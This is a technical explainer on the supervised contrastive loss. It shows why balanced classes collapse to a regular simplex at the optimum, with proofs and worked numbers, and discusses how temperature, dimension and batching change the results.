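# Optimal embeddings under the supervised contrastive loss: when classes collapse to a simplex, and what temperature, dimension and batches change

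## What does the supervised contrastive loss compute, and what is an optimal embedding?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to turn inputs, such as photographs, into vectors so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. The network has no target vector for any input and learns only from which pairs should be close together and which should be far apart. In the self-supervised version, the close pairs are altered copies of the same photograph, so training needs no labels. The supervised version also uses class labels and treats any two photographs of the same class as a close pair.

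*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) introduced the loss now called SupCon as an alternative to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which scores each example separately. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a 50-layer network trained with SupCon classified 78.7% of test images correctly, against 78.2% with cross-entropy. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the figures were 76.5% and 75.3%. These gains are modest, but theorists took an interest in SupCon because they can work out exactly what geometry it favours. The best-known result is that, for classes of equal size in a space with enough dimensions, the loss is lowest when every class shrinks to a single point and those points spread out as evenly as possible on a sphere.

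### From photograph to point on a sphere

Suppose there are K classes with n training examples each. The method of Khosla and colleagues makes two randomly altered copies of every example, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and calls each copy a view. More generally, with V views per example, each class contributes M = nV points and the whole set has KM points. Each view keeps the label of its example.

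A large network, the encoder, maps each view to a vector (2,048 numbers in the original experiments). A much smaller projection network then maps that vector to 128 numbers and rescales the result to length 1. The loss acts on this last vector, and below, "embedding" always means this vector. It is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The dot product of two unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical points, 0 for points at right angles and −1 for opposite points.

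The usual procedure after training is to discard the projection network and fit a linear classifier to the encoder's output. In the self-supervised setting, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reported that the layer before the projection network was more than 10% better for classification than the layer after it. It conjectured that the final output loses information because the loss trains it to ignore the alterations. The projection network also helps when training uses labels. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained SupCon without one, and accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71% on ImageNet and from 73.9% to 70.6% on CIFAR-100, with no change on the easier CIFAR-10.

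Theorems about optimal embeddings describe the output of the projection network, which practitioners usually discard. But this gap between theory and practice may be smaller than it looks. Koromilas and colleagues also tried keeping the projection network and classifying images by comparing them with the average embedding of each class. This method matched the usual procedure on three of four datasets and did two points better on the fourth.

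### The loss for one anchor

SupCon treats every point in turn as the anchor. Write zᵢ for the anchor's embedding. The other M − 1 points of its class are its positives, and the (K − 1)M points of other classes are its negatives. The anchor's loss is

ℓᵢ = −(1/(M − 1)) · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

Here p runs over the positives, a runs over every point except the anchor, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction inside the logarithm is one positive's share of the denominator. The anchor's loss ℓᵢ averages the negative logarithms of these shares over its positives, and the full loss averages ℓᵢ over all anchors. In the self-supervised version with two views, the anchor's only positive is the other view of the same example, and other examples of its class count as negatives.

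The position of the logarithm matters. When Khosla and colleagues averaged the shares before taking the logarithm, ImageNet accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 67.4%.

Separating the two parts of the logarithm makes the forces easier to see:

ℓᵢ = log Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) − (average over positives of zᵢ·zₚ/τ)

The second term falls as the anchor moves towards its positives, so it pulls them together. The first term grows with the anchor's similarity to any other example, including its positives, so it pushes the anchor away from all of them.

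Suppose a batch has two classes, cats and dogs, with two photographs of each and two views of each photograph, for eight points in total. The anchor is one view of the first cat photograph, so it has three positives and four negatives. Let τ = 0.5, and let the cosines be as follows.

| Point | Cosine with anchor | exp(cosine/0.5) | Share of denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat 1, other view | 0.9 | 6.05 | 36.4% |
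| Cat 2, first view | 0.6 | 3.32 | 20.0% |
| Cat 2, second view | 0.5 | 2.72 | 16.4% |
| Dog 1, first view | 0.2 | 1.49 | 9.0% |
| Dog 1, second view | 0.1 | 1.22 | 7.3% |
| Dog 2, first view | 0.0 | 1.00 | 6.0% |
| Dog 2, second view | −0.1 | 0.82 | 4.9% |

The denominator is 16.62. The negative logarithms of the three cats' shares of it are 1.01, 1.61 and 1.81, and this anchor's loss is their average, 1.48.

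Now suppose all four cat points coincide and all four dog points sit at the opposite end of the sphere. The loss becomes log(3 + 4e⁻⁴), about 1.12. It cannot reach zero because the denominator includes all three of an anchor's positives. Even with no negatives, the average over those positives could not go below log 3, about 1.10. In general, the loss cannot go below log(M − 1).

Because the denominator includes the positives, the loss acts to even out the anchor's similarities to them as well as to raise them. Khosla and colleagues derived the gradient, the direction in which a small move of the anchor raises the loss fastest. It weights each negative by its share of the denominator and each positive by its share minus 1/(M − 1), which is one third here. A training step moves the anchor away from points with weights above zero and towards points with weights below zero. Both views of the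 second cat have shares well below a third, so the step pulls the anchor towards them, with weights of about −13 and −17 percentage points. The first cat's other view has a share of 36.4%, above a third, so the step pushes the anchor slightly away from it.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) define the loss slightly differently in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They put views of the same example in one term and different examples of the same class in another, and combine the two terms with an adjustable weight. They also keep the anchor in the denominator.

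### Temperature as the size of the sphere

Dividing by τ before taking the exponential stretches the differences between similarities. In the batch above, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the share of the first cat's other view from 36% to about 94%. The closest dog view's share of the negatives' total rises from a third to nearly two thirds. A small temperature therefore makes the loss depend mostly on the largest similarities. Khosla and colleagues used τ = 0.1 throughout and found that lower values generally helped training until numerical instability set in.

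The temperature τ also has a geometric interpretation. Dividing every embedding by √τ changes the dot product zᵢ·zₐ to zᵢ·zₐ/τ, which is the quantity in the exponent. So SupCon at temperature τ on the unit sphere is the same function as SupCon with no temperature on a sphere of radius 1/√τ. The radius is 1.41 for τ = 0.5 and 3.16 for τ = 0.1. The rescaling doesn't change the angles between points.

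*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) uses this to drop τ from its formulas and keep only the radius. A theorem that holds for every radius therefore also holds for every temperature.

### Free embeddings in place of a network

In a real encoder, the embeddings cannot move independently, because changing one weight shifts all of them. Minimizing the loss analytically over millions of weights is out of reach, so most of the theory removes the network and treats the embeddings themselves as variables that can sit anywhere on the sphere. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed this approach for ordinary classifiers, and it is now called the unconstrained features model.

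The justification is that large networks are flexible. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, trace it to the universal approximation theorem, by which a big enough network can approximate almost any function. If a network can map the training inputs to any arrangement of points, the best arrangement it can reach is the best one possible. This is a reasonable argument about the lowest possible training loss.

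Treating the embeddings as free points leaves out a good deal, including the network's architecture. Graf and colleagues noticed that the ResNet-18 in their experiments ends in a layer whose outputs are never negative. Two vectors with no negative entries cannot have a negative cosine, so that network could not produce some of the arrangements that free points can form.

The model also leaves out the training inputs. Hong and Ling replaced the free points with small networks trained with ordinary classification losses, and found that a two-layer network may fail to collapse its classes, however wide it is, if the inputs have too few dimensions. They also showed that classes can collapse perfectly on the training set while performance on new data stays poor, because the classes overlap too much in the inputs. The free-embedding model cannot represent that failure because it assigns positions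 only to the training points. Mixon and colleagues wrote that it "has no hope of generalizing to a test set".

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, point out that gradient descent on free points follows a different path from gradient descent on a network's weights. A network might be able to represent the predicted optimum and still stop somewhere else.

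Work on SupCon usually simplifies further. Behnia and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, ignore the projection network and compute the loss over the whole training set at once, although in practice each training step uses a random batch. So the theorems are best read as describing the embeddings that minimize the loss, and whether a given network reaches them is an empirical question.

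### Collapse, the simplex and the matrix of cosines

Two properties define the arrangement that the best-known theorem singles out, and they are independent of each other.

The first is class collapse, where all M embeddings of a class are the same point, so every view of every cat has the same embedding. Lee and colleagues regard this as a defect for many purposes, because it erases differences within a class that could help when someone reuses the network for another task.

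The second concerns where the K class points sit relative to one another. They form a regular simplex if they are unit vectors that sum to zero and all pairs have the same cosine. The shape generalises the equilateral triangle:

- For K = 2, the points are the two ends of a diameter, with cosine −1.
- For K = 3, they are the corners of an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle, 120 degrees apart, with cosine −1/2.
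- For K = 4, they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron inside an ordinary sphere, about 109.5 degrees apart, with cosine −1/3.

For K classes, any two vectors of the simplex have cosine −1/(K − 1). If K unit vectors all have pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. The simplex vectors sum to zero, so c = −1/(K − 1). A squared length is never negative, so no set of K unit vectors can have a lower average pairwise cosine, and in that sense the simplex keeps the classes as far apart as possible.

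A regular simplex with K corners needs at least K − 1 dimensions, so five points cannot all be equally far apart in three-dimensional space. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 999 dimensions, but the standard projection network outputs only 128.

The loss depends only on the cosines between points, and rotating all the points together leaves every cosine unchanged, so an optimal embedding is never a unique set of positions. The matrix of pairwise cosines, with one row and one column for each of the KM points, can be unique. When the classes collapse to a simplex, this matrix has K blocks of ones along its diagonal, each M by M, and the value −1/(K − 1) everywhere else. For the cats and dogs, it is an eight-by-eight matrix with two four-by-four blocks of 1 and −1 in all the other cells.

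Much of the theory works with this matrix directly. Behnia and Thrampoulidis note that SupCon is a convex function of the matrix, so every local minimum is a global minimum, although it is not convex in the points themselves. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, also work with the matrix and handle several views per example by adding each view as a row of the data.

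An optimal embedding is an arrangement of all KnV points that minimizes the loss. One must exist because the loss is continuous and the sphere is compact. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images, two views of each image give 100,000 points to place. Collapse to a simplex is not obviously the best arrangement, because each anchor's loss depends on all the other points and the loss pushes apart points in the same class as well as points in different classes.

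## Why do balanced classes collapse to the corners of a simplex?

The proof finds a lower bound on the loss that holds for any arrangement of points, then works out which arrangements reach it. Graf and colleagues published this result for SupCon in 2021. Their proof sums the loss over training batches, which takes a lot of counting. The version below applies the same inequalities to the whole training set at once, with K classes of M ≥ 2 points each.

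### A bound for one anchor

An anchor's loss depends on KM − 1 cosines. The first step replaces them with sᵢ⁺, the anchor's mean cosine with its M − 1 positives, and sᵢ⁻, its mean cosine with its (K − 1)M negatives.

The argument uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average input. The exponential is convex, so the average of e⁰ and e², which is 4.19, is at least e¹, which is 2.72. For the exponential, the two sides are equal only when all the inputs are equal.

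Jensen's inequality applies separately to the two groups of terms in the denominator:

Σ over positives of exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) ≥ (M − 1)·exp(sᵢ⁺/τ)

Σ over negatives of exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ≥ (K − 1)M·exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)

The anchor's loss is the logarithm of the whole denominator minus sᵢ⁺/τ. Subtracting sᵢ⁺/τ outside the logarithm is the same as dividing by exp(sᵢ⁺/τ) inside it, so

ℓᵢ ≥ log[(M − 1) + (K − 1)M·exp((sᵢ⁻ − sᵢ⁺)/τ)]

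The bound depends on the cosines only through the gap between the two averages. For the cat anchor in the earlier table, the mean cosine is 0.67 with the positives and 0.05 with the negatives, so the bound is 1.43. The actual loss is slightly higher, at 1.48, because the cosines within each group are uneven.

### From one anchor to all of them

The right-hand side has the form log(a + b·eˣ), with a = M − 1 and b = (K − 1)M. Its second derivative is ab·eˣ/(a + b·eˣ)², which is positive, so this function is convex too. Because a and b are the same for every anchor, Jensen's inequality applies a second time, now across anchors. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the averages of sᵢ⁺ and sᵢ⁻ over all anchors. The full loss L then satisfies

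L ≥ log[(M − 1) + (K − 1)M·exp((s⁻ − s⁺)/τ)]

This step needs classes of equal size, since otherwise a and b would differ from class to class. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (Jeong, Sohn and Lee, 2026) proves that the simplex stops being optimal when class sizes are very unequal.

We still need to find the minimum of s⁻ − s⁺. The positives' average, s⁺, is at most 1. The negatives' average, s⁻, can reach −1 with two classes, but three points on a sphere cannot all be opposite one another, so its minimum is higher with more classes.

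### The sum of all the points

Add up all KM embeddings and take the squared length of the result. Expanding it gives the dot product of every ordered pair of points, including each point with itself. There are KM pairs of a point with itself, each contributing 1. There are KM(M − 1) pairs of different points in the same class, with average s⁺, and KM·(K − 1)M pairs from different classes, with average s⁻. A squared length cannot be negative, so after dividing by KM,

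1 + (M − 1)s⁺ + (K − 1)M·s⁻ ≥ 0

Solving for s⁻ gives

s⁻ ≥ −[1 + (M − 1)s⁺] / [(K − 1)M]

Since s⁺ is at most 1, the first bracket is at most M, so s⁻ is at least −1/(K − 1). The gap s⁻ − s⁺ is then at least −1/(K − 1) − 1 = −K/(K − 1).

By this inequality, tightening the classes does not conflict with separating them, which answers the concern at the end of the last section that pushing points apart within a class might help. When a class spreads out, the sum of its embeddings gets shorter, which limits how far the classes can point away from each other. With three classes of four points, the average cosine between classes can reach −0.5 if every class is fully collapsed, but it cannot go below −0.31 if the average cosine within classes is only 0.5.

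Putting the pieces together gives the lower bound on the loss:

L ≥ log[(M − 1) + (K − 1)M·exp(−K/((K − 1)τ))]

For the four cat points and four dog points at τ = 0.5, the formula gives log(3 + 4e⁻⁴), or about 1.12, the same value found earlier for two opposite clusters.

### Which arrangements reach the bound

An arrangement reaches the bound only if every inequality along the way is an equality, and each one imposes a condition.

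- The average s⁺ must equal 1. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so every pair of points in the same class must have cosine exactly 1, and each class collapses to one point.
- The sum of all points must be zero. Once the classes have collapsed, this means that the K class points sum to zero.
- Each anchor must have the same cosine with all its negatives. The cosine between classes A and B then equals the one between A and C, and by the same reasoning from B's side it equals the one between B and C. So all pairs of classes have the same cosine.

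Together these define a regular simplex. Conversely, a collapsed regular simplex meets every condition, including equality in the second use of Jensen's inequality, because all its anchors have the same loss.

The first two conditions fix the average cosine between classes, but the third still affects the loss. Suppose four collapsed classes sit at the corners of a square on a circle. Their embeddings sum to zero, and each has cosines 0, 0 and −1 with the others, for an average of −1/3. The regular tetrahedron has the same average, but with M = 4 and τ = 0.5, the loss is 1.425 for the square and 1.344 for the tetrahedron. Compared with the tetrahedron, the square's two neighbours at right angles add more to the sum of exponentials in the loss than its more distant fourth corner removes.

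In fewer than K − 1 dimensions the inequality still holds, but a regular simplex with K vertices doesn't fit, so no arrangement reaches the bound. A later section covers the best arrangement in that case.

### Why temperature and views make no difference

The temperature τ changes the minimum value of the loss but not the arrangement that reaches it. In the proof, τ is only a positive number that divides every cosine. Both uses of Jensen's inequality work for any such number, the squared-length argument doesn't involve τ, and the three conditions for equality concern only the cosines.

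The proof also doesn't depend on whether an anchor's M − 1 positives are other views of the same photograph or views of other photographs, because the loss weights them equally. Four photographs with one view each, two with two views each and one with four views all give M = 4, and the algebra is identical. Plain SupCon therefore collapses classes for any number of views. The proof doesn't cover losses that weight the two kinds of positives differently, such as the one Lee and colleagues study.

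For example, three classes with two photographs each and two views of each photograph give K = 3, M = 4 and twelve points in total. The lower bound is log[3 + 8·exp(−1.5/τ)]. The table compares the optimal arrangement with three others.

| Arrangement of the twelve points | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each class at one corner of an equilateral triangle | 1.223 | 1.0986 |
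| Classes centred on the same corners, but with the two photographs in each class 30 degrees apart | 1.293 | 1.314 |
| Six photographs at the corners of a six-cornered regular simplex | 2.246 | 8.000 |
| All points in one place | 2.398 | 2.398 |

In at least five dimensions, the third arrangement minimizes the self-supervised loss. That loss treats every photograph as its own class, so the same proof applies with K = 6 and M = 2. The arrangement does poorly under SupCon because each anchor has two positives that are no closer to it than its negatives are. When all points coincide, each of the other 11 points contributes 1/11 of the denominator, so the loss is log 11 at any temperature.

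Much of the minimum is the fixed term log(M − 1). For all of CIFAR-10 with two views per image, M is 10,000. At τ = 0.1, the lowest possible full-batch loss is 9.2104, of which log(M − 1) accounts for 9.2102. A network that mapped every image to the same point would have a loss of 11.51. The absolute size of a SupCon loss is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with this formula.

### How much of the loss does the result depend on?

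SupCon pulls together different photographs of the same class, but classes can collapse without this attraction. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study a loss in which the positives are only views of the same example and the denominator contains only points from other classes, so no term compares two different photographs of the same class. They prove that, for balanced classes and d at least K − 1, its minimum still has all views of all examples in a class at one point, and the class points at the vertices of a regular simplex.

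By the squared-length inequality, the average cosine between classes can reach −1/(K − 1) only if s⁺ equals 1. A loss that pushes different classes as far apart as possible therefore also collapses each class, provided that nothing pushes members of the same class apart. SupCon does push them apart, because its denominator includes the positives. The first use of Jensen's inequality shows that this does not prevent collapse, because for a given average cosine with the positives, their contribution to the denominator is smallest when all of those cosines are equal, as they are when classes collapse.

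Classes also collapse under losses without the logarithm and exponential. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that compare one positive with k negatives. Each loss is a function of k numbers, each of which is the anchor's similarity to one negative minus its similarity to the positive. The function must be strictly convex and increasing in each input. If the anchor and positive are drawn independently from the same class and the negatives come from other classes, classes collapse at the minimum of every such loss, for any k, as long as d is at least K − 1. With balanced classes, the class points form a regular simplex. The proof above uses the same two properties, convexity and monotonicity, of the function log(a + b·eˣ).

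### The theorem for batches

To allow for training in batches, Graf and colleagues fix a batch size b and define the loss as a sum over every possible batch of b points, including batches in which the same point appears more than once. Their theorem assumes that:

- all classes have the same number of points,
- K is at most d + 1,
- b is at least 3, and
- the embeddings lie on a sphere of some fixed radius, which can be any positive number.

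The last condition covers every temperature, because a temperature of τ is equivalent to a radius of 1/√τ. The third excludes batches of two points, where the loss is zero wherever the points are. If the two points share a class, each anchor's only positive is also the only term in its denominator, so the loss is zero. If they belong to different classes, neither has a positive, so they contribute nothing.

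Let Cₗ be the number of ways to choose a batch and a class so that the class has exactly l entries in the batch. In terms of τ, the theorem states that the total loss is at least

Σ, for l from 2 to b, of l·Cₗ·log[(l − 1) + (b − l)·exp(−K/((K − 1)τ))]

and that an arrangement reaches this value if and only if the classes collapse to a regular simplex. Each logarithm is the full-batch formula with l in place of M and b − l in place of (K − 1)M. The exponent is unchanged.

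We can't prove this by minimizing each batch's loss separately and adding up the results, because the best arrangement for a batch depends on how many points it contains from each class. For example, no arrangement is best for both a batch with five cats, two dogs and two horses and a batch with three of each. The proof has to show that these differences cancel when the loss is summed over all batches.

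The proof has four steps. The first applies Jensen's inequality to the positives and negatives of each anchor, as in the full-batch proof, and then across the anchors of one class in one batch. The second groups all combinations of batch and class by l. Every combination in a group has the same function log[(l − 1) + (b − l)eˣ], so Jensen's inequality can merge the group into a single term.

The third step counts the total weight on each pair of points. The merged term sums cosines between points of different classes, batch by batch, and Graf and colleagues reverse the order of the sum to find this weight. For a class with m of the N points, every pair with one point in the class and one outside it gets the same weight within a group, which is the number of batches divided by m(N − m). If all classes are the same size, this weight is also the same for every class, so the sum over batches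 is a multiple of the plain sum of cosines over all pairs of points from different classes.

In the fourth step, the squared-length inequality bounds that plain sum, and the equality conditions lead to the simplex as before. As a numerical check, Graf and colleagues ran gradient descent on twelve points in a plane. The average batch loss ended at 12.12016, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

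Neither this theorem nor the full-batch result is a special case of the other. The whole training set, with each point appearing once, is only one of the many batches of size N in Graf and colleagues' sum. Real training also differs from the theorem's setting because both views of a photograph always enter the batch together. Graf and colleagues point out that their definition includes such batches, but their theorem concerns the sum over all batches, and training with paired views samples only some of them.

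### Is the optimum unique?

The equality conditions imply that, for balanced classes, every arrangement that reaches the minimum has cosine 1 within classes and −1/(K − 1) between them. Two sets of points with the same cosines differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the optimal embedding is unique apart from those.

Vock and colleagues reach the same conclusion without needing to know the minimum in advance. Their theorem holds for every τ, any class sizes of at least two points, and K at most d. They look for the best matrix of cosines in three steps.

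First, relabelling the points within a class, or swapping two classes of the same size, does not change the loss. Because the loss is a convex function of the matrix, averaging all the matrices that these relabellings produce from an optimal matrix gives one that is at least as good. The average is also simpler, with a single value for each pair of classes and a single value within each class (apart from the ones on the diagonal).

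Second, they show that two optimal matrices can differ only by a constant added to every off-diagonal entry. Such a shift leaves the loss unchanged, because adding the same number to all of an anchor's similarities multiplies the numerator and denominator of each share by the same factor. The loss is strictly convex in every other direction, so optimal matrices cannot differ in any other way.

Third, raising the cosine within a class always lowers the loss, so it must equal 1 at the optimum. This fixes the constant, so the optimal matrix is unique. The matrix has rank at most K, so K dimensions are enough to hold the points.

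When classes are balanced, the only remaining unknown is the cosine between classes. The loss increases with this cosine, so the optimum takes the lowest value that K unit vectors allow, −1/(K − 1). The assumption that K is at most d is slightly stronger than necessary here, because the simplex fits into K − 1 dimensions and the direct proof also covers d = K − 1.

### Could training get stuck somewhere else?

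Gradient descent may not find the best arrangement. The loss could have other local minima, where every small move of the points raises the loss even though a better arrangement exists elsewhere.

Some arrangements stop gradient descent without being local minima. If all points coincide, every pull and push on a point acts along the line through it and the centre of the sphere, so none can move it along the sphere's surface. Gradient descent that started exactly there would never leave. But slightly separating the classes lowers the loss, so a small random disturbance is enough to escape.

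Convexity does not settle the matter by itself, because the matrices of cosines that points in d dimensions can produce do not form a convex set, unless d is as large as the number of points. Behnia and Thrampoulidis close this gap under some conditions. They let the embeddings lie anywhere inside the ball as well as on its surface, and they assume that d is greater than K and that

τ > 2 / log[(KM − 1)/(M − 1)]

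Under these conditions, they prove that every local minimum is a global minimum. For balanced classes it is the collapsed simplex.

Their proof first shows that classes collapse at every local minimum. If two points of the same class sit in different places, moving each slightly towards the other produces a change in the loss with three parts. Two of them can never raise the loss, because the exponential is an increasing function. The third lowers it as long as each point's share of the other's denominator is below 1/(M − 1), the same threshold as in the gradient of Khosla and colleagues.

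The condition on τ keeps all shares below that threshold even in the worst case, where one positive coincides with the anchor and every other point is on the opposite side of the sphere. This case is very pessimistic because it puts even the anchor's other positives as far away as possible.

The rest of the proof relies on d being greater than K. The collapsed points span at most K dimensions, so at least one direction is orthogonal to all of them. If the arrangement were not optimal, moving the points slightly in that direction would lower the loss, which is impossible at a local minimum.

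The condition on τ seems restrictive at the temperatures people use, although Behnia and Thrampoulidis describe it as "not restrictive in practical settings". For large balanced classes, the threshold is about 2/log K, which is 0.87 for ten classes, 0.43 for a hundred and 0.29 for a thousand. The theorem would cover the τ = 0.1 used by Khosla and colleagues only with around 485 million classes or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Behnia and Thrampoulidis conjecture that it can be relaxed.

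Working with the ball also leaves a smaller gap, because normalized embeddings must stay on the surface. An arrangement could be a local minimum there even if a path through the interior leads to a lower loss.

The evidence at lower temperatures comes from simulations. Vock and colleagues minimized SupCon directly over free points with ten classes, ten dimensions and τ = 0.1. The classes collapsed every time, for class sizes ranging from equal to proportions of 1:2:…:10. Graf and colleagues started with 300 random points on a circle, 100 from each of three classes, and gradient descent on the loss moved them to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Neither experiment meets the theorem's requirement that d exceed K. The results suggest that the loss landscape is benign well beyond the conditions of the proof, although a few runs on small problems cannot rule out local minima that random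 starting points rarely reach.

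## If the optimum is the same at every temperature, what does temperature change?

The collapsed simplex has the lowest loss at every temperature, but the temperature τ determines how much higher the loss is for every other arrangement. At the temperatures people use in practice, some arrangements quite different from the simplex have almost the same loss.

### The cost of missing the simplex

Suppose every class has collapsed to a point and every pair of class points has the same cosine c. The loss is then

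L = log[(M − 1) + (K − 1)M·exp(−(1 − c)/τ)]

This is the lower bound from the previous section with 1 − c in place of K/(K − 1). When M is large, the part of the loss above the fixed term log(M − 1) is very nearly

log[1 + (K − 1)·exp(−(1 − c)/τ)]

We can compare the simplex with an orthogonal frame, in which the K class points are all at right angles, so c = 0. With ten classes, the simplex has c = −1/9, so its angles are about 96 degrees instead of 90. The table gives the loss above log(M − 1) for both. When all points coincide, this value is log 10 = 2.303. The last column shows how much of the drop from there to the simplex's loss the orthogonal frame achieves.

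| τ | Simplex | Orthogonal frame | Difference | Share of the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00013 | 0.00041 | 0.0003 | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 1.377 | 1.461 | 0.084 | 90.9% |

The orthogonal frame's loss is 0.116 higher than the simplex's at τ = 0.5, but only about 0.0003 higher at τ = 0.1, a difference that would be hard to notice on a training curve.

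The difference is largest near τ = 0.5 and shrinks again at higher temperatures, because dividing by a large τ makes all differences in the loss smaller. The last column corrects for this and falls steadily toward 90% as τ rises. The limit is 90% because the loss is nearly linear in the cosines at very high temperatures, and the orthogonal frame's gap between same-class and different-class cosines (1) is 90% of the simplex's (10/9).

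The slope of the loss, which training follows, shows the same pattern. Starting from the orthogonal frame, lowering every cosine between classes by 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.011 at τ = 0.5 and by 0.00004 at τ = 0.1, so the force towards the simplex is about 270 times weaker at the lower temperature. Raising the learning rate doesn't fully fix this, because it also amplifies the much stronger forces within each class at low temperature.

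A low temperature also concentrates the remaining repulsion on the closest classes. This doesn't change the optimum when the embedding space has enough dimensions for the simplex, but it matters when there are too few, as a later section explains.

### Spread inside a class

At low temperature, the loss also does little to discourage one kind of spread within a class. Suppose the classes are far enough apart that an anchor's negatives add almost nothing to the denominator. Write sₚ for the anchor's cosine with positive p, and s̄ for the average of these M − 1 cosines. The anchor's loss is then approximately

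ℓᵢ ≈ log(M − 1) + log[average over positives of exp((sₚ − s̄)/τ)]

Expand the exponential to second order, as 1 + x + x²/2 with x = (sₚ − s̄)/τ. The linear terms average to zero, because s̄ is the mean. The quadratic terms average to v/(2τ²), where v is the variance of the anchor's positive cosines. Since log(1 + y) is close to y for small y,

ℓᵢ − log(M − 1) ≈ v / (2τ²)

The average cosine s̄ has dropped out, so the variation among the cosines matters, not their size. If all the points in a class have cosine 0.8 with one another, those cosines have zero variance, just as they do in a class that has collapsed to a point.

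The gradient from Khosla and colleagues shows why. Its weights on the positives add up to minus the negatives' total share of the denominator. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the four dogs hold 27% of the denominator, so the three cat weights add up to −27 percentage points. The net pull on an anchor towards its own class is therefore exactly as strong as the push from the other classes. Once the negatives' share is close to zero, the positives still move one another until their cosines are equal, but almost nothing draws the class together as a whole.

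The example with three classes, two photographs per class and two views of each photograph shows how large the effect can be. In the previous section, one arrangement had the two views of each photograph in the same place and the two photographs of a class 30 degrees apart. A second arrangement, possible in eleven dimensions, has all four points of a class 30 degrees from one another. The table compares the loss of each arrangement with that of the collapsed simplex.

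| Arrangement within each class | Extra loss at τ = 0.5 | Extra loss at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two pairs of points, 30 degrees apart | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Four points, all 30 degrees apart | 0.051 | 0.000004 |

At τ = 0.1, the more spread-out arrangement has almost no loss penalty, while the less spread-out one has a large penalty. In the two-pair arrangement, each anchor's positive cosines are 1, 0.87 and 0.87, with a variance of 0.0040. The formula gives a penalty of 0.199, and the true value is 0.216.

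M equidistant points need at least M − 1 dimensions, so the 10,000 points of a CIFAR-10 class cannot be equally far apart in 128 dimensions. Random scatter around the class centre makes their distances fairly close to equal, though. Suppose the average cosine within each of ten classes is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and the scatter is random in the 119 dimensions that the class centres don't use. The cosines within a class then have a standard deviation of about 0.018. At τ = 0.1, this unevenness raises the loss by about 0.017, and the smaller gap between classes adds another 0.001. The total is under 1% of the 2.3 by which the loss drops when points go from all coinciding to forming the simplex. At τ = 0.5, the same scatter raises the loss by about 0.24, or 15% of the possible drop, almost entirely because of the smaller gap.

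This derivation has limits:

- The deviations from the average cosine must be small compared with τ. For larger deviations, the cost grows roughly like the gap between the largest and the average cosine divided by τ, which is slower than 1/τ².
- The negatives must be negligible, which requires the gap between same-class and different-class cosines to be well above τ·log K. That is 0.23 for ten classes at τ = 0.1 and 0.69 for a thousand. Early in training the gap is smaller, and the negatives pull each class together strongly.
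- The formula compares loss values and doesn't describe where training ends up. Collapse is still the only minimum.

The last point assumes that nothing else pushes the points of a class apart. A self-supervised term in the loss does push them apart, and whether classes collapse then depends on τ, as the next section explains.

### A variant in which temperature sets the angle

Vock and colleagues study Soft SupCon, a version of the loss that averages over all points other than the anchor, instead of only the anchor's positives. It gives weight 1 to points of the same class as the anchor and a fixed weight ε, between 0 and 1, to points of other classes. Setting ε to 0 gives SupCon.

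With these weights, an anchor's loss is the cross-entropy between two distributions over the other points. One is the list of weights, rescaled to sum to 1, and the other is the list of shares of the denominator. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. Each share is proportional to exp(cosine/τ), so at a match, exp(cosine/τ) is 1/ε times as large for a same-class point as for a different-class point. Taking logarithms,

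(same-class cosine) − (different-class cosine) = τ·log(1/ε)

If the same-class cosine is 1, the different-class cosine is 1 + τ·log ε. Vock and colleagues prove that this is the unique optimum, apart from rotations and reflections, under three conditions:

- K is at most d,
- the total number of points is greater than 2d + 4, and
- τ is low enough that the different-class cosine is at least −1/(K − 1), the simplex value.

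The condition on the number of points forces classes to collapse. The matching argument fixes only the difference between the two cosines, so cosines of 0.95 within classes and 0.85 between them would do as well as 1 and 0.9. But points that all have cosine 0.95 with the rest of their class need about as many dimensions as there are points, and with more than 2d + 4 points there aren't enough dimensions.

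Solving 1 + τ·log ε = −1/(K − 1) gives the temperature at which the classes form a regular simplex:

τ* = K / ((K − 1)·log(1/ε))

For ten classes and ε = 1/e, the different-class cosine is 1 − τ. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.9, so different classes are only 26 degrees apart. It falls to 0.1 at τ = 0.9 and reaches the simplex value of −1/9 at τ = 10/9, or about 1.11.

Vock and colleagues print a different formula for this temperature, with K and K − 1 swapped, which gives 0.9 in the same example. This formula disagrees with their own result for the cosine. They report a regular simplex in simulations at τ = 0.9, but the cosine formula predicts equal angles of about 84 degrees there.

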